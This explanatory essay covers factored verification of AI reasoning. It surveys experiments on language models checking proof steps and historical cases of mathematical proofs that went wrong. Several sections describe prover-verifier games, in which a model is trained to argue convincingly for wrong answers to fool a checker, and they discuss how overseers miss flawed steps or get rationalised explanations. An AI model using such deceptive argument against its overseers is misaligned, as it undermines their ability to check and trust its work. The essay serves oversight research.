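Before Ought studied judging, it tried dividing up the work of solving problems. In late 2018 it asked 103 programmers to solve mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each worked for ten minutes, then passed on the code and notes to someone who hadn't seen the problem before. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical puzzle. The relay teams spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

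One puzzle went through 41 people without being solved. They all missed a one-line bug in the code, because finding it meant understanding both the puzzle and a long program in ten minutes. The relay went better when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which the next person could do without knowing its purpose. The experiment had no comparison group, many puzzles got little attention, and the players had no time to develop good methods, so it can't show how practised teams would perform.

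John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought the outcome had been predictable. In a 2022 post that he labelled a deliberately one-sided rant, he argued that people are generally bad at *problem factorization*, or splitting a hard problem into pieces that others can solve separately. He wrote that anyone who has worked at a company has seen this. In his example, a business owner who knows what she wants and a lawyer who knows contracts will usually write a worse contract together than one person who knows both, even though people have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to solve that problem. A participant told him that the notes in the relay were mostly useless until somebody ignored them and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. Wentworth didn't deny that some work divides well, as on assembly lines. But he argued that a safety plan built on factorization needs nearly every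 part of the problem to divide, and could fail because of a single part that doesn't.

An engineer who agreed with him described designing complex devices in teams of about ten. Team members had to keep explaining things to one another, because the best fix for a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm. Replacing the ten with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project.

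Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that he had also expected the relay to go badly. Before anyone played, he had guessed that one puzzle would take more than fifty times as long in relay as it would take him working alone. He was more hopeful about AI because copies of one model would share a goal and avoid office politics, and because developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but said that if the plan depends on them, testing them on people should be a high priority.

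Wei Dai, who was sceptical of such plans, argued that economists trace much of the inefficiency in organisations to members wanting different things, a problem that copies of one model might not have. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also worried that workers in a very large tree would pass the most persuasive answers upwards, even if every worker was honest.

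Wentworth's criticism applies most directly to dividing up the work of solving a problem. In factored verification, the prover can solve the whole problem and split up only the finished argument, so the workers don't have to invent anything or coordinate. This avoids most of what went wrong in the relay, but a decision about one part can still depend on facts about another, as the engineer described. The judges of the film reviews had that problem too, even though they weren't asked to solve anything. Wentworth was more optimistic about factorization in mathematics than in real-world problems. In a proof, the writer can list everything a step depends on, whereas the sentence that changes the meaning of a quote may be anywhere in the review.

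## Experiments with models that write and check steps

Ought's film-review experiment covered only about 50 claims, too few to show whether dividing an argument helps people judge it. Researchers who use language models as checkers can give the same proofs to dozens of models and compare different ways of splitting the proofs. They can also train the model that writes the steps or reward it for deceiving the checker. Most of these experiments use competition mathematics because experts can grade the solutions.

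### How often models miss a wrong step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent olympiads. Human experts then spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on something the solution hadn't justified, or built on an earlier mistake. By this strict standard, 780 steps were wrong.

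Twenty-nine models then tried to judge the steps. For each one, Pandit and colleagues report the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps. These two averages are enough to recover the separate rates:

| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 95% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% |
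| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

The averages don't show which rate is for correct steps. The table is based on the assumption that it is the higher one, because Pandit and colleagues found that weak checkers mark nearly every step as correct. An overseer learns almost nothing from GPT-4.1's approval, which multiplies the odds that a step is correct by only 1.1, while GPT-5's approval multiplies them by 4.4.

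GPT-5's false alarms hurt an honest prover less than their rate suggests. GPT-5 rejected about 6% of correct steps, and the solutions averaged nine steps. If the false alarms were independent, only 58% of the fully correct solutions would have passed, but at least 86% did. The false alarms must have been concentrated in a few solutions, or in solutions that also contained real mistakes.

Developers had been training models to judge steps for years before this. In *process supervision*, a model gets feedback on each step of its reasoning, with or without feedback on its final answer. Balcan and colleagues credit Uesato and colleagues (2022) with showing that this improves reasoning, and Lightman and colleagues with later showing that it works better than feedback on answers alone. The models that score the steps are called process reward models. According to Pandit and colleagues, they measure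 only whether a step *could* lead to the right answer, and a false step sometimes can. One such model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on an older benchmark and 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

A learned checker's verdicts also affect what the prover writes next. Balcan and colleagues prove that a checker trained on recordings of another checker's exchanges can accept far more wrong steps than one trained on exchanges it took part in. In their example, the checker wrongly rejects a good step, and the prover responds with a new attempt containing an error that rarely appears in the recordings. They also give cases in which allowing a checker to miss one more error removes an arbitrarily large number of false alarms, so requiring it to miss none can greatly increase false alarms.

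### Reading the whole proof or one part at a time

A checker with a fixed budget can read a whole proof several times or look more closely at its parts. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared these approaches, always rejecting a proof if any one reading found an error. Their best method reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. They tried it with GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad solutions that people had graded:

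| Method | Flawed proofs rejected | Correct proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole proof | 66% | 92% |
| Whole, halves and quarters | 82% | 85% |

When the second method accepts a proof, the odds that the proof is correct increase by a factor of 4.6, up from 2.7. Using seven readings instead of one would be expected to help, but the method also did better than repeated readings of the whole proof that used a similar amount of compute. Majority voting over those repeated readings barely helped, because most readings miss the harder flaws.

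Some of the extra rejections were justified. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but human graders had marked correct. Nine contained serious errors that the graders had missed, nine contained minor errors, and for the other two GPT-5's objections were nonsense. When the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B rejected proofs that the graders had marked correct, 18 of the 20 objections examined were nonsense. Scoring strong models against human grades therefore understates how well they check proofs, and the grades may no longer be accurate enough to measure the best models.

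Telling a model to check a proof step by step can also make it less accurate. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tried three sets of grading instructions in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* and found that a strict step-by-step version led models to reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped by 27%. Naik and colleagues suspect that a model reading step by step overlooks how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent problem. But these instructions were also stricter than the others, and strictness alone could have caused many of the rejections.

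If missing context is the problem, each step can be written to include its own context. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as modules in ordinary language. Each module gives its premises, its conclusion, a proof, and the other modules it relies on, much as a step does in Lamport's format. The model then checks each module separately and decides in a final pass which objections matter.

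An AI's attempt at an olympiad problem illustrates this. One proposition showed that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative. In a later lemma, the AI treated this as meaning that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the proposition but has members of both signs. The rewritten proof put the proposition right beside the lemma, and the checker caught the error.

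On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini caught about 90% of wrong steps over eight runs with or without modules, but with modules it wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps. Errors in research papers were harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a known error. Modules also helped on these, but after eight runs each method still missed roughly 40% of the errors. The team also used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 66% of these with modules and 54% without, a difference of about three errors. About 77% of its objections were correct with or without modules.

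The rewriting accounts for part of the benefit. When the model read the rewritten proof in one go, it did better than with the original, though not as well as when it checked the modules separately. It also did worse than with the full method when it checked the original steps one by one, whether or not it could see the rest of the proof. Splitting a proof seems to work best when each piece includes a statement of what it depends on.

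The rewriting is also the method's weak point, because the same model rewrites the proof and checks it. The model may fix a mistake in the original without flagging it and then approve its own version. Barkallah and colleagues have the model compare its version with the original and repair any differences, but it may miss the same mistake again.

Checking a proof step on its own can help even when the checker is no more capable than the model that wrote it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on writing and checking proofs in a very simple formal language. The models often wrote an invalid inference in the middle of a proof but rejected the same inference when they saw it alone. Even the best models did this, so some of their errors come from losing track within a long argument rather than misunderstanding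 the logic.

### Translating steps into logic

In principle, a program could judge each step if a model first translated it into a formal language such as Lean. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, identify two ways this can go wrong. If a proof argues from a to b and then from b to c, a strong automatic prover may find its own way from a to c, which doesn't show that either of the proof's steps is valid. The translation may also drop an assumption or reverse an implication, so Lean proves a different statement.

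FaithSieve therefore splits each step into smaller inferences, looks for suspicious ones, and translates those into Lean. A model scores how well each translation preserves the original's assumptions and conclusion, and the system ignores translations that score too low. The system then tries to prove the inferences that look right, and for those that look wrong, it tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample. It treats a failed attempt as inconclusive.

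Wang and colleagues tested it on 350 olympiad-style proofs, some correct and some flawed. The table shows how often each version either named the first wrong step or rightly said there was none:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole proof | 72% | 54% |
| Check small inferences in ordinary language only | 73% | 71% |
| Full system without the small inferences | 61% | 62% |
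| Full system without the translation filter | 71% | 71% |
| Full system | 81% | 74% |

Splitting helped the small model much more than it helped GPT-5.4. The small model gained 17 points from checking small inferences in ordinary language, and the rest of the system added only three. GPT-5.4 gained one point from splitting alone and another eight from the rest. This is some of the best evidence that finer steps help weak checkers in particular. But GPT-5.4 scored lower with Lean and no splitting or filtering than it did by just reading the proof, so formal evidence about the wrong statement can be worse than none.

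Failure to find a formal proof is weak evidence that a step is wrong. *ProofGap* (2026), a benchmark built from 3,015 textbook exercises in analysis, cites earlier results in which several models wrote many correct proofs in ordinary language but almost never proved the same problems in Lean. The models invented library entries or left proofs unfinished. The benchmark gives models one step at a time to formalise, so a failure at least points to a particular place in the original solution.

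*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies step checking outside mathematics, while a model is still reasoning. For every step, the model lists the premises used, any background assumptions, and the conclusion. A model translates these into formulas, and a solver tests whether the premises and assumptions contradict the negation of the conclusion. If they do, the conclusion follows. If the step scores too low, the reasoning model goes back and tries again.

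Hu and colleagues tried this with seven models on eight sets of reasoning questions. On one set of logic problems, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 54% to 80%. On another, the share of Gemini 2.5's steps that the solver couldn't verify fell from 76% to 28%, although its accuracy also fell, from 79% to 78%. The results didn't always improve. On one set of questions, for example, the share of Gemini's steps that the solver couldn't verify rose from 63% to 69%.

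The solver can confirm that a conclusion follows from an assumption, but not that the assumption is true. If a step has a gap, the model can fill it with a background assumption, such as "a father is a parent". A language model then decides whether the assumption is acceptable. This is easy in the father example, but in an economic argument people may disagree most about the assumptions.

### Can a weaker model check a stronger one?

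Hard2Verify comes closest to testing this directly, since small models had to judge solutions written by some of the strongest models of 2025. Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance on individual steps. On whole solutions, the much newer gpt-oss-20B scored 84% and GPT-5 scored 90%, averaging each model's accuracy on correct and flawed solutions. A single wrong step makes a solution count as flawed, and the strict grading often marks several steps wrong after one mistake, so a checker can miss some of them and still reach the right verdict.

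Naik and colleagues found a similarly modest gap in 2026. On olympiad proofs written by language models, the same average ranged from 77% for Qwen3.5-35B to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four small models rejected correct proofs about as often as the leading models, but accepted flawed ones 13 percentage points more often on average. The small models were also less consistent when asked the same question three times.

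Naik and colleagues noticed two patterns in how GPT-OSS-120B came to accept flawed proofs. Sometimes it repeated the bad reasoning and agreed with it. At other times it worked out a missing justification itself and treated it as part of the proof, as human readers also tend to do. One set of instructions used this gap-filling by asking the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

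Checks using even the strictest set of instructions found only 108 of 140 known errors. Checks using a dozen sets together found nearly all of them but rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues then settled on twelve checks using eight different sets of instructions, and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight checks. This raised the small models' accuracy by up to nine points and brought Qwen3.5-35B roughly level with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

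However, the small models got these instructions from Claude Code, a coding agent that found them by trying many versions on proofs whose grades it had access to. The improvement carried over to other models and other olympiad proofs, but nobody has shown that it carries over to reasoning too advanced for anyone to grade.

The gap can be far wider when checking requires the model to write a formal proof. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), models tried to prove that 103 programs were correct and that 103 others had bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 92% of its claims and reached a correct verdict on 57% of the programs. Three weaker models did so much worse that *Neuro-Formal Verification* describes only GPT-5.6 Sol as useful for the task. The weaker models fell further behind on proving programs correct than on finding bugs, so they are better suited to the role of opponent in a debate than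 to that of a checker, who has to approve good work.

These experiments provide little evidence about overseers much weaker than the prover. In Wang and colleagues' test, the proofs came from GPT-4o, which is older than all the checkers. Where the gap was wide, as with Qwen2.5-7B on Hard2Verify, nobody tested whether splitting the steps further helped. Experts could also grade all the problems. None of the provers was trying to fool its checker, so the miss rates are averages over accidental mistakes.

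### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A *prover-verifier game* deals with deception directly by training a prover to fool the checker. The version used for mathematics goes roughly as follows:

1. A large model plays two roles. As the helpful prover, it tries to solve a problem correctly and convincingly. As the deceptive prover, it argues for a wrong answer.
2. A small model, the verifier, sees solutions from both and learns to predict which answers are right. The problems have known answers, so the researchers can tell it when it is wrong.
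3. The researchers train both provers again, rewarding them for solutions that convince the improved verifier.
4. They repeat the last two steps for several rounds.

If this works, the verifier learns to recognize the deceptive prover's tricks, and the helpful prover learns to write in a way that the deceptive one can't imitate. Anil and colleagues introduced such games in 2021 for yes-or-no questions, where the prover only had to argue convincingly for "yes". Kirchner and colleagues applied them to grade-school mathematics in 2024, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. As the models trained, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the deceptive prover's.

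*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) calls the improvement for human readers the property overseers need most. The decline matters just as much, because the training also produces a model that is better at misleading people. An overseer benefits only if she knows that the model she is checking is in the helpful role.

Training for legibility also reduced accuracy. The helpful prover got about 60% of the problems right, while a model trained only to be correct got 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only for correct answers and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier and loses reward if it changes the answer. A deceptive translator sees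 the correct answer so that it can argue for a wrong one.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, with about 16,000 grade-school problems. On 1,024 new problems, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |
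| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |

The translator recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, but it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly have scored much lower than the solver. There is little evidence on whether its solutions are easier to check. In the second round, the deceptive translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had improved. The honest translator's solutions also became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. They add that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

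The verifier also may not have been weaker at math than the translator. It had fewer parameters, but it came from a newer family of models. A convincing test would use a verifier that couldn't solve the problems alone and measure how often that verifier accepted false solutions with and without the translation.

In both versions of the game, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right. The verifier therefore has no direct incentive to catch a false step in a solution that happens to reach the right answer. The translator also doesn't have to preserve the solver's reasoning. This does no harm in mathematics if the translated proof is valid. But when a model gives advice about a decision, an overseer may want to know why it gave that advice, and a translator could give her a tidy argument that played no part in the recommendation.

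Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write their modular format directly, which would combine the two approaches. Checkers could then judge each module without a separate translation step, where an error could disappear. They expect this to add little work for the prover, but haven't tried it.

### Splitting a goal to find a proof

Models also split problems into steps to help solve them. Suppose a model's next step is correct 10% of the time. It would write a correct twenty-step proof in one go about once in 10^20 tries. If a perfect checker rejected each bad step immediately, and every correct step made progress, the model would need to attempt only about 200 steps. Balcan and colleagues prove a version of this for checkers that make mistakes, where the errors the checker misses determine how often the finished reasoning is wrong.

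Zhou (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented TLAPS Proof Generation with Large Language Models*, shows the method on a simple theorem, that x + x is even for every natural number x. The model proposes two subclaims, that x + x = 2x and that 2x is even. TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+, first confirms that the subclaims together imply the theorem, then tries to prove each one. It proves the first but fails on the second, so the model splits the second into two claims, that 2x is a natural number and that it leaves no remainder when divided by 2. TLAPS can prove both.

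*Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* tests a later version on 119 theorems, 26 of them about distributed protocols and 93 from mathematics. The model gets four attempts to split each claim, and TLAPS spends up to 45 seconds on each thing it has to prove:

| Method | Protocol theorems proved | Mathematical theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| TLAPS alone | 0% | 44.1% |
| TLAPS with a program choosing definitions | 38.5% | 49.5% |
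| GPT-5 writes the whole proof | 3.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5 splits the goal | 42.3% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp writes the whole proof | 0% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp splits the goal | 50.0% | 59.1% |

Splitting proofs looks far better than writing them whole, but syntax explains much of the difference. Only 16% of GPT-5's whole proofs were valid TLA+, compared with 87% of its splits, which it could write in a simpler format. Running the definition-choosing program and also asking GPT-5 for whole proofs would have proved 54.6% of the theorems, the same share as splitting. With DeepSeek's model, splitting proved 57.1%, while the combination would have proved 52.9%.

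Lean provers work in a similar way. In *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici et al., 2026), a model sketches a proof in ordinary language, writes each step as a Lean statement with a placeholder for its proof, and replaces the placeholders with proofs one by one. After each step, Lean reports any errors. A separate agent checks the finished file, because the prover sometimes stops while errors remain. Working with the system, a cryptography researcher formalised a recent result in two days, which revealed a small gap in the original argument.

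Splitting a proof in a way that helps a machine find it may not help anyone check it. During the search, a bad split only wastes time, because a proof assistant such as TLAPS or Lean will reject any proof that relies on it. In one attempt, the model proposed the theorem's contrapositive as a subclaim, which was logically valid but brought it no closer to a proof. A person checking an argument without a proof assistant lacks this protection against a split chosen to hide a flaw.

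The steps also end up sized for the automatic prover. One generated proof shows that if x and y are whole numbers, 0 < y < x and x + y + xy = 80, then x = 26. It rewrites the equation as (x + 1)(y + 1) = 81, then concludes that x = 26 and marks this as obvious. A human reader would have to list the ways of factoring 81 and see that only 27 × 3 fits. Another generated proof has separate subclaims for 97³ = 912,673 and 9 + 7 = 16, though it needed neither. Such extra steps aren't a problem for TLAPS, but they take up a human reader's attention.

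Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026), in *Solver Agent*, split calculations in theoretical physics into steps to help the reader. Their system records every assumption, derivation and piece of code in a ledger. Separate agents rerun the computations and add their verdicts, and a researcher can go back and revise any step. Morgensztern and colleagues used the system to prove a theorem in string theory, but they say that it doesn't certify correctness and that a well-organised record can still contain a flawed argument.

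## Cases from mathematics before AI provers

Mathematicians relied on reasoning they hadn't checked long before AI systems wrote any. They can't verify every result they build on, so they tend to trust papers by people they know or in journals they respect. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this a "trust bottleneck". A few referees read each paper, mathematicians work through the important ones in seminars, and a theorem comes to seem safe after others have used it for years without trouble. None of these readers has to certify every step. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist quoted in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), says that checking complex proofs has come to depend on "a fragile web of trust".

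### Two swaps that can't both be made

The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. William Story, an editor of the journal that published it, added a note covering some cases Kempe had missed. Mathematicians accepted the result for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found that the proof didn't work.

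Kempe removed one country, coloured the rest of the map, and put the country back. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so he could always choose one of those. The hard case is when five neighbours use all four colours, say red, blue, green, yellow and blue again, in that order around the missing country. If no unbroken chain of red and green countries links the red neighbour to the green one, swapping red and green along the red neighbour's chain makes that neighbour green and frees red for the missing country. The same trick works if no red–yellow chain links the red neighbour to the yellow one. If both chains exist, Kempe argued as follows:

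1. The red–green chain is a wall between the first blue neighbour and the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow on the first blue neighbour's side turns it yellow and leaves the yellow neighbour alone.
2. The red–yellow chain is a wall between the second blue neighbour and the green one. Swapping blue and green on the second blue neighbour's side turns it green and leaves the green neighbour alone.
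3. No neighbour is blue any more, so the missing country can be blue.

Either swap works on its own. But the first swap turns some yellow countries blue, and these may include part of the red–yellow chain. The second swap can then spread through the gap in that chain and turn the green neighbour blue. Heawood drew a map on which this happens.

A checker who saw only step 2 and knew that a red–yellow chain exists would be right to approve the step. But the chain's existence, though true when Kempe established it, may have been false by the time he used it. Anyone could judge his individual steps, but together they didn't form a valid proof. Splitting them further would have helped only if he had also said which colouring each statement was about. Lamport's concurrent algorithms go wrong in a similar way when one process changes something another relies on.

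Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, and Georges Gonthier later checked a proof of it in the proof assistant Coq.

### A counterexample without a bad step

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, found that readers could also miss errors in work they studied closely. In 1992–93 he wrote a paper that became part of the foundation for a new area of algebraic geometry. Several groups worked through it in seminars and built on it. Voevodsky noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong only when he lectured on the material in 1999–2000, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He couldn't save the lemma as stated, but he proved a weaker one that was enough for every application. Voevodsky (2014) concludes in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* that hardly anyone checks a technical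 argument in detail when it is hard to check, resembles correct arguments, and comes from a trusted author.

Voevodsky's other error lasted longer. Around 1990 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about spaces and their algebraic descriptions. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the theorem had to be false, but he couldn't say where their proof went wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and decided that it didn't apply. Either side could have been mistaken, and Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013. According to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren’t What They Used To Be*, he then added a note to his list of publications warning that Simpson had shown the main theorem to be false.

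Like the honest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's physics experiments, Simpson knew that a conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. He even had a counterexample, which they usually lacked, yet the question still took fifteen years to settle. Reputation may explain the delay. Voevodsky recalls that other researchers stopped using the theorem, but that nobody challenged its two well-known authors. Avoiding the theorem kept the error from spreading but didn't settle who was right.

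According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky thought that a mathematician's work was 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification, and that more original ideas need more checking. In a 2012 interview quoted in Rodin's *Univalent Foundations and Applied Mathematics* (2022), he predicted that papers would sooner or later become too difficult to check in detail and that errors would then accumulate. By then he was developing new foundations for mathematics, designed to make proofs easier to check by computer.

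### Twelve referees and a proof too large to certify

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was too large for its referees to check fully. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal-sized balls is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. The proof, which Hales completed with his student Samuel Ferguson and announced in 1998, combined about 300 pages of text with an enormous computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who ran a seminar on it and reported after four years that they were 99% certain it was correct. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees couldn't certify it and never would, because they had run out of energy.

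The referees had tested many claims, some of which took weeks to confirm, and found every one correct. This is good evidence that Hales was careful, but weaker evidence that every step was right. The referees could judge the steps they chose, but they couldn't check them all. The *Annals* published the text in 2005 anyway.

### The step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12

In the best-known dispute of recent years, over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, the critics said exactly which step they rejected, but that didn't settle the matter. The conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. It says, roughly, that c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. One of the exceptions is 3 + 125 = 128, for which the product is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30.

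In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture using what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. The papers were long, introduced a lot of new vocabulary and depended on his earlier work. Project LANA (2026), an international group trying to formalise the theory in Lean, says in its interim report that many outside experts couldn't tell which points they needed to check.

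In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded that the proof failed in the third paper, where Corollary 3.12 is supposed to follow from Theorem 3.11, and that small changes wouldn't fix it.

The strategy, much simplified, is to take a quantity h that measures the size of a possible exception and show that N × h ≤ h + C, where N is at least 2 and C is fairly small. Then h is at most C/(N − 1), and a bound of that kind leads to the abc conjecture. To reach the inequality, Mochizuki links separate copies of ordinary number systems through only part of their structure. In a toy example from Project LANA, whole numbers other than 0 factor into primes, and polynomials with coefficients modulo 3 factor in the same way. The two systems can therefore be matched so that multiplication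 agrees, although 1 + 1 means something different in each. The difficulty is to work out which facts about one system still hold in the other.

Mochizuki measures sizes using several copies of the real number line. Scholze and Stix followed the identifications between these copies around a diagram and found that two routes to the same place gave different answers. One route leaves a size unchanged, while the other multiplies it by the average of the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to about half of a prime chosen at the start. If the prime is 101, that average is about 859. A correction large enough to make the routes agree would make the inequality useless, like putting N × h on both sides of the simplified version.

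Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had created the contradiction themselves by treating as identical things that his theory keeps separate. Project LANA agrees with them that the routes differ and that correcting for the difference would ruin the proof. But it reads Corollary 3.12 as calculating a single size in two ways on the same side of the link, not as comparing sizes across it, so the diagram's failure isn't by itself a flaw. On this reading, the proof needs the two calculations to be compatible for some suitable choice of data. The project calls this condition "not manifestly false" and believes that proving it would be enough for abc, but has no proof. Mochizuki describes the two calculations as "tautologically equivalent", but ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) states that the original papers don't clearly explain how.

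### Why more detail didn't help

Mochizuki answered criticism with a further 65-page manuscript on the logical structure of his theory, according to the blogger Peter Woit's post *ABC is Still a Conjecture*. In Woit's earlier post *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*, a supporter, Ivan Fesenko, is described as arguing that the sceptics hadn't spent the two years of continuous study that the theory requires. Woit answered that a clear technical refutation of the Scholze–Stix argument would do more to change minds. Scholze was still unconvinced in 2020, when he wrote that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work", in a comment that a reader later quoted under *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*.

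Mochizuki (2026) describes a vicious cycle in *On the Formalization of IUT*. When he tells people that the disputed logic is very simple, they are insulted or can't believe that something so simple proves so much. They won't study hundreds of pages without first seeing a transparent summary of the argument, but he and his supporters say that nobody can properly understand the logic without studying the papers.

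The extra pages explained the theory around the step but didn't give outsiders a subproof they could check. The wording made that omission harder to see. Part of the argument relies on two objects being "linked". Project LANA points out that if "linked" means only that the two have the same form, the claim is trivial, because any two objects of that type do. A proof in Lean would require a definition of the word. In ordinary prose, readers can supply a meaning that makes the argument work or fail, depending on which they expect.

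Scholze and Stix named the step they thought failed, as an honest opponent in a debate should, but hardly anyone else could judge it, so most mathematicians had to decide whom to believe. Joshi (2024), in *The status of the Scholze-Stix Report*, says the critics' report was widely accepted because Mochizuki and the experts around him did not give satisfactory answers or examples. But he believes that any rejection should rest on a complete understanding of the proof's ideas. Kedlaya concluded from talking to experts that the apparent inconsistency came from a miscommunication, and considered the question still open.

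Peer review didn't produce agreement either. The journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021. Fesenko defends this choice in *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes*, arguing that specially appointed editors made the decision and that 90% of the world's experts in the relevant field work in Japan. If he is right, the journal was well placed to find knowledgeable referees, but outsiders had few independent experts to consult.

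### Trying to write the step in Lean

Project LANA's five core members include Hoshi and two leading Lean users, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz. Commelin had said that a Lean check of IUT made sense only if people who knew the theory were involved. The group began intensive discussions in February 2025 and kept running into the same obstacle, which its members call the wall. They took a year to state it precisely. Hoshi, whose job was to explain the theory to the others, said in March 2026 that he hadn't yet fully succeeded, since many of them still saw a wall.

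After the group located the problem, Topaz wrote a skeleton of the argument in Lean up to the disputed point. Mochizuki's side then wrote code to bridge the gap. Mochizuki considers this a success that records the logic of the theory's final portion "in a nonnegatable fashion". But he also calls the code skeletal and not yet suitable for release, and places it early in the first of five planned stages. Project LANA says the code doesn't get past the disputed point and contains many black boxes, which are parts assumed rather than worked out. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from these assumptions, but not that anyone can justify them.

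The project's July 2026 report gives no verdict and includes no Lean code. Many members think the original paper contains no proof that could be formalised, though not all agree. Nobuo Kawakami, who has offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw in IUT, also helps fund the project.

In December 2026, Alpöge announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture, working "heavily heavily" with Claude, according to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026). Another proof of the conjecture doesn't show whether Mochizuki's argument works, because Corollary 3.12 would still need its own proof. Kempe's argument for the four colour theorem was likewise flawed even though the theorem is true.

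### Three large proofs that passed

Hales responded to his referees' verdict by starting Flyspeck, a project to write a completely formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. He first reorganised the argument in a book, which he called a blueprint for formal proofs. He and his collaborators finished the formal proof in 2014.

The team that formally proved the Kepler conjecture split the work between two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. HOL Light checked the mathematical text, along with nearly a thousand difficult inequalities that many processors could prove separately. Isabelle checked that a list of possible counterexamples was complete, and HOL Light then ruled them out. The main theorem in HOL Light is that the Kepler conjecture is true *if* the inequalities hold and the list is complete. This has the same form as a skeleton with black boxes, except that the team had also proved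 the steps in the boxes. A person still had to confirm that the completeness statement in HOL Light meant the same as the theorem Isabelle had checked.

The odd order theorem was a different kind of test, because few people doubted it. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning it can be built up in stages from commutative groups. Their proof filled a whole issue of a journal. Gonthier's team finished checking it in Coq in 2012. The team worked from two books, one for each main part of the proof, which group theorists had published after decades of simplifying the argument. People who understood the whole proof had therefore already done much of the work of dividing it into manageable pieces.

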